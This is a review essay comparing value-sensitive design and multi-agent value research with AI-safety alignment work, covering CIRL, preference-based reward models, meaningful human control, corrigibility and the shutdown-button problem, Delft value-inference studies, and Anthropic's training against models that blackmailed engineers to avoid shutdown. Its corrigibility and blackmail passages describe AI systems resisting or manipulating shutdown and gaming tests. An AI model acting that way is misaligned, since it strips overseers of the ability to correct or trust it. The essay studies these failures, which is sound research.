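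In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) criticise models that treat values as fixed or consider one value at a time. They point out that people can argue from the same value to opposite conclusions. Of two people who care about their community, one may defend a polluting factory because it brings jobs, and the other may oppose it because it pollutes. Tzeng and Dignum, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, still think that multi-agent systems are the right framework for such conflicts, so their criticism comes from within the European school.

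### A robot that doesn't know the reward

Safety researchers usually begin with a reward function, a formula that scores what happens. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns to act so that its total score is high. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning for value alignment. First, a robot that copies a person's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want the *person* to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that the person does the task efficiently while the robot watches, which is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. The robot would learn better if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee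 is, and if it asked questions.

Their alternative, which the field calls CIRL, is a game between a human $\mathbf{H}$ and a robot $\mathbf{R}$:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{H}}, \mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, the two $\mathcal{A}$s are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The reward $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$ depends on what the human wants, represented by a parameter $\theta$ from the set $\Theta$. $P_0$ is the probability distribution over the initial state and $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows $\theta$. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though no one has programmed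 either as a goal.

An example from the paper shows why teaching matters. A person makes two items, which may be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Without the robot, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would infer from two staples that the person cares mostly about staples, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at first but gains about 4 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones,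 but the human demonstrators were also simulated.

CIRL makes the strong assumption that there is a single human, who knows what they want and does not change their mind. The best solutions also require the human and the robot to agree on their strategies in advance. The researchers call this clearly infeasible in reality, but think the solutions could help train people to be better teachers. They suggest extending CIRL to several people with competing objectives but leave that to others. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed to solve such games and relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally, but still assumes that the human knows the reward.

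From a VSD point of view, CIRL's main omission is a process for working out what $\theta$ should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information about the reward, an account that leaves out indirect stakeholders.

### The formula behind reward models

Developers of large models mostly use a simpler method. They collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, fit a reward model to the choices, and train the AI system to get a high score from that model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work for video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The reward model came from the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. If options $A$ and $B$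 have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and it approaches 100% as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. In training, the computer adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

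In their 2017 method, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the answer. They also let raters say that two clips were impossible to compare, but left those answers out of the data. Leaving them out is harmless when raters are judging which robot does the better backflip, but when they are choosing between an answer that respects privacy and one that prevents harm, "impossible to compare" may be their most informative answer.

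Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in which the human can only state preferences. This restriction removes most of what made CIRL cooperative, because a rater who chooses between two video clips can't explain the choice.

### An illustration with ten euros

In an invented example, Anna has 8 euros and Ben has 2. Under a norm, 1 euro moves from the richer person to the poorer at each of two steps. The equality score is the reduction in the gap between their wealth, divided by their total wealth. The score for keeping one's earnings is the negative of the richer person's loss divided by the same total.

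| | Anna | Ben | Gap | Equality | Keeping one's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 6 | | |
| After step 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| After step 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Alignment (average per step) | | | | **+0.2** | **−0.1** |

The Barcelona formula gives one number for each value, which shows that the norm serves one value at the expense of the other. If both values count equally, the combined result is +0.05, but it turns negative once equality has less than a third of the weight. Whether the result is positive or negative therefore depends on the weights, which the formula can't supply.

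How equality is scored makes little difference here. Sierra and colleagues' own measure, which divides the gap by the richer person's holding, gives about +0.21. Averaging over steps matters more. A norm that stopped after one step would also score +0.2, although it would leave a gap of 4 euros instead of 2. If the modeller counts the idle second step, the score falls to +0.1.

In a CIRL version, a robot treasurer would not know how much weight a person gives to equality. If it starts by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then sees the person choose the transfer, it can rule out any weight below one third, and its average estimate rises from one half to two thirds. This inference is sound if the person chose on principle, but Ben may have chosen the transfer only because he wanted the money.

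Suppose that 73% of raters prefer the outcome with the transfer. Bradley-Terry gives a difference in reward of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. With the 10% allowance for random answers, the same votes give about 1.13. Because both numbers are calculated from a single pooled percentage, neither shows whether the other 27% hold a different value, such as that people should keep what they earn, or share the majority's value and misread the question. Asking the same raters again a week later could help separate the two groups, since people with a conviction would mostly repeat their answer and people who had misread the question would mostly change it.

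### When a preference is not a value

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. They prove that standard preference training then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The rule does not account for how much is at stake for each person. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

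Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result. As a partial remedy, they estimate a range of scores for each output instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that the data are missing something. But random error also counts as hidden context, so someone still has to find out whether the raters disagreed or made mistakes.

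Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a broader critique in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a model that learns only the preferences misses what produced them. Using a single score also assumes people can always trade one value off against another. They add that people depart from their own interests in systematic ways, such as fearing losses more than they welcome gains, while the usual formula treats these departures as random noise. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that is awkward for CIRL as well. It shows that one can't rule out, from behaviour alone, that a person is actively working against their own preferences.

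Formal work in both the European tradition and the safety community uses preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that most alignment papers they read rely on preferences without defining values. On the European side, Sierra and colleagues define a value as a preference, but they keep a separate score for each value and each agent until someone decides to combine them, while a standard reward model combines everything at the start. Separate scores make it easier to see which value was outweighed, though they still contain none of the reasons behind them.

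The main defence of preferences is practical. Comparisons are quick and need no expertise, and people can often recognise good behaviour they could not demonstrate or describe. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. By contrast, the Barcelona model needs a full list of states and a formula for every value, which is feasible for a two-player game but not for a chatbot.

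Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and have all the relevant stakeholders negotiate those standards. Although they worked at MIT, Berkeley and two British universities, their conclusion is close to design for values and to the Barcelona group's focus on norms. They present it as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it. Stakeholders may also not agree, which is an old problem in VSD.

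### Meaningful human control

Both communities also have theories of control, for cases where a system gets people's values wrong. The Delft theory grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had said precisely what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Following VSD, it presented them as requirements for designers.

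*Tracking* requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if circumstances were different. If there were children near a target, the system would have to detect them, and if a commander then had reason to call off the attack, its behaviour would have to change. A system can get good results without meeting this requirement. In one of their examples, a program told huskies from wolves without a mistake by detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

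*Tracing* requires that one can trace what the system does back to at least one person who designed or used it and who properly understood its moral significance. The model is the drunk driver, who can't drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible for having decided to drink. Similarly, a pilot who has no time to overrule an automatic collision-avoidance system can still be responsible for not checking it beforehand, or its designers may be responsible if they made such a check impossible.

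*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends on how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, whereas control in ordinary engineering is a causal link, like the one between a steering wheel and the wheels of a car. An automated car could therefore satisfy the tracking condition with nobody at the wheel, and a car with an inattentive "safety driver" could fail it. Researchers have also applied the theory to medicine, as in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software.

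The theory leaves open whose reasons count, provided that they are human. They may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's. A system could be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call such control necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They treat the choice of relevant reasons as a separate moral question, on which people who accept the theory can still disagree. This is reasonable in philosophy, but engineers have no test to run until someone else has answered the question. The theory also leaves the required reliability of the tracking to be decided for each application. In legal debates the concept has stayed rather vague and contested, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

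### Corrigibility

Most of the Delft examples involve machines that misread the world. Researchers at MIRI, with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, worked instead on a machine that understands its situation well and has a reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". Such a system must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new systems it builds must also be corrigible.

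They studied a miniature version of the problem, a machine with a shutdown button. The machine acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Its ordinary goal is a utility function $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, $U_S$, rewards it for shutting down. Simply switching from one to the other when someone presses the button does not work. If shutting down earns too little, the machine has a reason to prevent the press. If it earns too much, the machine has a reason to cause one, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues therefore tried to make it indifferent:

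$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The term $f(a_1)$ adjusts the machine's score so that, whatever its first action $a_1$, its expected score is the same whether or not someone presses the button. It has been proved that such a machine shuts down when the button is pressed and won't accept even a small loss on its ordinary goal just to change the chance of a press.

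But the method fails in two ways. First, the machine won't give up anything, however small, to make sure that other machines it builds obey the button. If it writes software for heavy construction equipment, and a version without a shutdown command is slightly more convenient, it will choose that version. Second, it can gain by pressing the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. If the machine builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for a press is therefore 10 points, and the machine expects 10 points either way.

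Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all their conditions. They thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but that the failure to pass on the shutdown command would be harder to fix. They also suggested that a solution might have to give up maximising utility altogether. They answered the objection that nobody would rely on a literal button by saying that the button is only a small model for studying a machine's incentives. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) later proposed giving the AI the goal of being shut down instead, and answered the objection that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button.

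*Corrigibility*, published a year before CIRL, also contains an objection to the idea behind CIRL, that a machine unsure of its goal will welcome correction. Soares and colleagues argue that the machine would accept correction only within its programmers' account of how to learn the goal, and that this account may be wrong. If the programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that requires, it might experiment to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

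Similarly, an order to stop in CIRL is evidence about $\theta$. A robot with the right model of how people express what they want should obey, but one with the wrong model may discount the order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hope for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", but such a proof would still depend on the model of the human.

### Who may press the button?

Suppose an official finds that the city's energy adviser underestimates how much heat badly insulated flats need, and orders it to stop. A corrigible adviser stops, without having hidden the evidence beforehand or left a copy of its tariff program running elsewhere. The Delft standard also requires that someone at the city understand how the adviser sets prices. Otherwise the official may give the order too late or for the wrong reason, and the adviser is not under meaningful human control even though it obeys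 every order.

The two theories can also conflict. Suppose the official orders the adviser to hide a price rise from tenants, against the city council's rules. An adviser that refused could be tracking the reasons that matter, since the theory allows the council's reasons to outweigh the official's. Soares and colleagues require that the machine's programmers be able to correct it, so the official can rely on the same power only if the programmers intended the official to have it. If they did, a corrigible adviser would let the official reprogram it to keep quiet. Soares and colleagues were trying to avoid a machine that decides for itself which corrections are justified.

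## Experiments: identifying people's values and training on their preferences

The formulas in both traditions take people's values as an input but can't determine what those values are. Researchers at Delft have tried to infer them from people's choices and writing. The AI labs mostly decide what good behaviour is, or pay people to compare examples of it, and then measure how reliably training produces it.

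### Finding the values in 3,000 opinions on energy

The invented city with its energy adviser has a fairly close real counterpart. In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what they found important for future energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market, and could write a reason for each option they supported. In all, 1,376 people took part, and Delft researchers have been reusing their answers since.

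In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) tested Axies, a method for finding the values that matter in a particular context. The Hybrid Intelligence programme partly funded the work. The researchers consider general lists of values too abstract for practical decisions. They compared Axies with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, which includes security, tradition and benevolence. They suspect that a resident can more easily choose between preserving the landscape and energy independence than between "security" and "self-direction".

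Axies has two stages. In the first, each annotator reads opinions alone and writes down the values behind them. A language model turns every opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so opinions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software shows the annotator the opinion that differs most from everything the group has read and from the values that annotator has noted. A few people can therefore cover a large collection without reading all of it, and they stop when new opinions no longer change their lists. In the second stage, the annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they merge the pair, reword it or leave it alone. Finally, they write down what a person who holds each value wants.

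Six researchers, in two groups of three, applied Axies to 3,221 opinions on energy and 59,461 on lifting Covid-19 restrictions. Each researcher spent a little over an hour reading per subject, and each group took about two hours to combine its members' lists of values. Both groups' energy lists included community, support and some form of fairness. One group also listed "distrust", the view that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems, while the other listed "freedom" instead.

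To check whether the two groups had found the same values under different names, the Axies team compared which of 100 sample opinions crowd workers had labelled with each value. Every value on one list shared at least one opinion with some value on the other. This standard is easy to meet because it requires only one shared opinion, and the team acknowledges that it could not test the result statistically.

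Axies did better in the comparison with Schwartz's list. Two policy experts rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. For energy policy, they rated the energy values well above both Schwartz's values and the Covid ones. In a separate test, 72 crowd workers labelled opinions with values from the lists. They found Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed with each other more about where those values appeared, though their agreement was low with every list. But they found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's.

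This is decent evidence for context-specific values and weaker evidence for Axies. Liscio and colleagues did not compare their hybrid method with one without AI, such as people reading a random sample of opinions, so the experiment can't show that the software helped. All six annotators were highly educated, between 20 and 35, and already doing research related to values. Some knew too little Dutch to read the originals, so the group worked from machine translations. Farmers or pensioners from the municipality might have drawn up a different list of values.

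### What people choose and what they write

A list of values doesn't show which ones a person puts first, so Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) tried to work out each resident's priorities in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*. Van den Hoven and Jonker are co-authors, so the study brings together design for values and hybrid intelligence. It covers the five values that annotators had found at least 250 times in the residents' reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

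The simplest method uses only the points. The researchers link a value to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons for that option mention it. A value's score for one resident is then the total number of points that the resident gave to the options linked to it:

$$U_v = \sum_{o} L(v,o)\, c_o$$

Here $c_o$ is the number of points for option $o$, and $L(v,o)$ is 1 if value $v$ is linked to that option and 0 if it isn't. Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so it came first or tied for first whatever a participant chose.

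The better methods use each resident's written reasons to correct the links. They are based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something will treat it as a reason when they decide. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to the option in which residents organise their own energy and 40 to the market option. She explains the first choice by writing that people should decide for themselves, and gives no reason for the second. On points alone, cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation each score 100, while self-determination and nature each score 60.

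Because she didn't mention the three top values, the method assumes they played no part in her first choice and removes their links to that option, which lowers them to 40. Self-determination now ties with nature at 60, and a tie-breaking rule puts self-determination first because she wrote about it. It makes sense for self-determination to come first, but nature, which she never mentioned, comes second only because it didn't originally rank above self-determination.

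Choices and reasons gave quite different pictures of the municipality. Averaged over all participants, leadership ranked last when the researchers used only the points and first when they used only the reasons. The low rank is partly an artefact, since leadership was linked to only three of the six options. Still, a council that looked only at the points could easily have missed how many residents wanted somebody to take charge.

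To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the consultation read residents' points and reasons and judged which of two values each resident cared about more. The combined method matched these judgements 3.31 times as well as the points alone did. This sounds more impressive than it is:

- The evaluators agreed with each other in only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both of them made, and the researchers calculated the ratio from those 122.
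- The researchers chose pairs of values on which their methods disagreed, which makes the methods look further apart than they usually are.
- The evaluators had read the residents' reasons, which favours any method that uses the reasons. Simply counting the values in each resident's reasons did about as well as the full combination.

Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right.

In a follow-up, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues put the ratio at 2.64. The first study had linked cooperation to large-scale energy generation based on 17 mentions, fewer than its own threshold of 20. The follow-up dropped that link, which may explain some of the difference.

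The follow-up also tested whether an AI system that can question only some residents should start with those whose choices and reasons conflict most. The researchers simulated this with a Dutch language model that learned to recognise the five values, using annotators' existing labels in place of residents' answers. Starting with the most inconsistent people worked no better than picking people at random. One problem was that this method tended to select residents whose reasons seemed to conflict with their choices because they had written very little.

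### Five readers, fifty texts

These methods assume that readers can recognise a value in a text. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) had five people label 50 of the reasons given by Súdwest-Fryslân residents with 20 values based on Schwartz's theory. The five readers' agreement on the values was 0.0144, barely above chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on the topic of each text, scoring 0.514.

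The researchers tried to predict how each reader would label a text instead of averaging out the disagreement. With no information about the reader, a small language model scored 0.217 on a measure where 1 means no missed values and no false alarms. When the prompt included ten examples of how that reader had labelled sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, the average score rose to about 0.35. This was a pilot with five readers and an 8-billion-parameter model, and current models might do much better.

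The disagreement between readers is harder to dismiss, because it makes agreement with annotators an unreliable measure of success. If five people interpret a sentence in five ways, a model that matches one of them has learned how that person reads it, but perhaps nothing about the resident who wrote it. The disagreement doesn't refute the case for context-specific lists, since the readers used general values, which had also proved hard to apply consistently in the Axies experiment.

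*AI and My Values* (2026) avoids this problem by consulting the people concerned. Participants chatted with a text-based AI about their daily lives for about a month. The researchers then compared the values the AI inferred with a human baseline and studied what the participants thought of its ability to recognise their values.

### From one resident to a whole population

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), from Delft and Barcelona, fit this work into a three-step framework, which is a proposal and not an experiment. The first step is to identify the values that matter in a context, as Axies does. The second is to estimate how each person ranks them, as Siebert's team tried to do. The third is to combine the individual rankings into one for the whole group.

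The paper acknowledges two weaknesses on its own side: VSD methods usually reach few people, partly because they need human moderators, and Axies involves stakeholders only passively. It suggests that software agents go back to people with questions. In its example, an agent finds that the values it has estimated for a citizen called Amber are far from the group's. It then tries to find out whether the list of values lacks something she cares about, whether it estimated her values wrongly, or whether she disagrees that she differs from the others.

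Aggregation involves an ethical choice, however good the data are. Suppose three residents rate the importance of the landscape at 2, 3 and 8 out of 10. One rule picks the number with the smallest total distance from all three ratings, which is 3. Another picks the number that minimises the largest distance from any one rating, which is 5. The second rule protects the person in the minority, but it is easier to manipulate. If the third resident exaggerates and says 10, the first result stays at 3 and the second rises to 6. Liscio and colleagues warn about this weakness. Lera-Leri (2024) also asks how to combine different value systems into a consensus that an AI system could align with. Tzeng and Dignum reply that how to aggregate values is fundamentally a normative question, which optimisation alone can't answer.

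Research on all three steps continues. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two techniques familiar from AI safety to estimate value systems. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) is about reaching agreement between different value systems and cites the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation.

None of the Delft experiments trains an AI system to act on the values identified. In the talk *Self-Reflective Hybrid Intelligence*, Jonker presented Axies and then asked how to align AI with people's values once they have been identified. Jonker's answer was partly to have a second, more transparent system monitor the first. It could check, for example, that no sizeable group's share of the results differs much from its share of the input. This check would catch an AI energy adviser that offered insulation grants almost only to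 homeowners, but it would not train the adviser to behave differently.

### Training on written principles

The labs have concentrated on this step, changing what a system does. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained systems on contractors' comparisons. Five years later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described "constitutional AI", which replaces some of the human comparisons with the model's own. The model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a short list of written principles, then uses principles of this kind to judge which of two answers is less harmful. In that work, people still compared answers for helpfulness.

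Anthropic now has a much longer constitution, a document on how its Claude models should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how best to get a model to behave in line with it. They studied a failure of earlier models, which in fictional tests sometimes took unethical opportunities to achieve a goal or protect themselves, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's shorter post about the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

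Most of the figures come from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests. The researchers gave copies of it different kinds of further training:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
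| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model saw about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in situations very like the test, yet improved only a little. It learned much more from examples that gave good reasons. In the most efficient training set, the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the AI gave careful advice.

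Claude wrote this training text in several steps. In the last step, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training, so nearly all of the benefit came from the quality of the explanation.

In the Dutch energy study, Siebert's team learned more about residents from their reasons than from their choices. Claude similarly learned more from reasons than from examples of good choices. Both results fit the argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences leave out the reasons behind them. But the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân wrote their own reasons, whereas a model at Anthropic wrote the ones Claude learned from, to fit a document by the company.

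### Does the training carry over?

A model can learn to pass a test without becoming better behaved in general. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on dilemmas built to resemble their tests, misbehaviour on the tests fell, but scores on separate automated audits did not improve. They consider this kind of training risky because it hides the symptom that would have alerted developers to the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

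The advice data did better on an older version of the audits, even though it looked nothing like the tests. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably also did better on those audits. With a large enough set of these documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

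The researchers think the original failure occurred because the model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model used tools in a dramatic situation, it drew on ideas about AI from its original training text, including science fiction. They cite as evidence that it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also warn that a model taught the constitution through documents may learn to recite it without acting on it.

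The study concentrated on one family of failures, mostly in older models, so it is limited evidence of how well its methods would work on other failures or newer models. The tests also have limits. After an experiment in which AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, Anthropic noted that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment. It also had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

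### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models have to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment covered only what the operator wants. OpenAI still makes human intent the foundation, but it now also asks its models to apply wider human values.

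Some of the five values would be familiar to value-sensitive design researchers in Seattle or Delft. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to what Friedman and Nissenbaum meant by autonomy in 1996. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, including indirect stakeholders, but being affected does not entitle them to direct the model. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. If the city built its energy adviser on an OpenAI model, the adviser should consider the tenants, but the tenants could not give it instructions unless they were also its users.

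The earlier 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included guidance on tone and formatting, but OpenAI has since retired much of the detailed material on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz mainly criticized the new examples, many of which have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document and that it is exploring new training methods.

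### What each side counts as success

The Delft researchers judge their estimates by whether they agree with what people think a text or a choice expresses, while the labs judge a model by whether it behaves well on a test. A system could do well on either measure and badly on the other. It could rank a resident's values perfectly but not use the ranking when it gives advice. A model that never blackmails anyone could still weigh the landscape against heating bills in a way that most residents would reject.

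The labs' results are also more precise than the Delft group's, largely because the labs study an easier part of the problem. Almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so a lab can count violations and report a fall from 22% to 3% without a theory of values. There is no such agreement on whether a sentence about wind turbines expresses a concern for nature, fairness or local control, and the Delft group has measured this poorly.

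Researchers have mostly tested the European methods on small systems or in a single context, often on the same few thousand Dutch sentences, while the labs' methods shape models that very many people use for many purposes. The labs can also study values on that larger scale. *Values in the Wild* (2025), for example, identifies 3,307 different values expressed by an AI and 2,483 expressed by people in real conversations, whereas an Axies list has about a dozen. The human count includes only values that people stated explicitly, so it leaves out the implicit ones that Axies annotators look for. This difference in scale doesn't show whose account of values is right.

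### Were the people consulted affected?

The residents of Súdwest-Fryslân had a stake in the survey because a citizens' forum turned its results into recommendations, which the municipal council approved unanimously. But the Delft researchers ran their experiments on the finished survey, so their estimates affected nobody, and evaluators rather than residents judged them. Most of the crowd workers who tested Axies came from Europe, but nothing suggests that they lived in the municipality.

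On the lab side, the contractors of 2017 had no stake in how a simulated robot moved. Smart and colleagues found that 77% of the alignment papers that used human raters did not say how many raters there were. Written principles move the decision further from the public, because a company writes them and a model then applies them to millions of words of training text. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI ran a pilot in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback on the 2025 Spec. A pilot with users still misses indirect stakeholders.

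One way to give the public a larger role is a "moral graph", which the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* proposes as an alternative to a constitution. Participants reason about which values apply in a given situation and which of two values is wiser there. Software then combines their judgements to determine which values should guide a model in each context. This is much closer to VSD than paying contractors to compare answers, though the result still depends on who takes part.

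Liscio and colleagues suggest a simpler way to improve their experiments by letting participants directly correct the AI's estimate of their values and change their choices. This would replace the evaluators' guesses with the participants' own answers. A lab could run the same test with far more people because it already has users.

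## Systematic reviews of the value alignment literature

Two reviews of research on "value alignment" came out in 2026. McKinlay and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bath, published theirs in March in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Smart and colleagues, half of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, followed in August. In the first review, the field is a mixture of philosophy, research on norms and attempts to build virtuous machines, whereas in the second it consists almost entirely of training AI models on preferences. Their reference lists share only about seven works. Much of the difference comes from how each team looked for papers.

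### Searching for a phrase

McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers classed as computer science. Their first search, on 7 November 2023, was for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained "value alignment", "alignment problem", "value-based reasoning" or "human preference", together with a term such as "AI" or "agent". It returned 535 papers, of which 90 passed the screening. To pass, a paper had to discuss how people and machines could come to act in aligned ways, and it had to define value alignment, at least indirectly.

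The early results suggested to the team that virtue ethics, the social contract and multi-agent systems were also relevant, so they ran two more searches. The one for virtue ethics and the social contract added 31 papers, and the one for multi-agent systems added 8. They then followed up 75 works from the papers' bibliographies and kept 44 of them, which brought the total to 172. (The separate counts add up to 173, perhaps because of a duplicate.)

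The reviewers coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers and read 85 in full. For the full reading, they chose papers on how to build or model aligned systems and left out those on governance, the moral status of AI, or a single value such as fairness. One person did all the coding, labelling passages without a fixed list of categories and then grouping the labels into six themes.

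Each of these choices affects how the field appears in the review. About a quarter of the papers from Scopus came from the search for virtue ethics and the social contract, and virtue ethics is, unsurprisingly, one of the three ethical theories the review compares. A paper on artificial virtuous agents is among the three most heavily coded papers for three of the six themes. The rule against single-value papers would exclude many VSD projects, which often focus on one value, such as privacy.

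The review by McKinlay and colleagues probably misses a good deal of safety research. They searched Scopus, which they acknowledge leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences. They also excluded online forums because posts there may get less scrutiny, though they note that many of the people who align modern AI systems write on such platforms.

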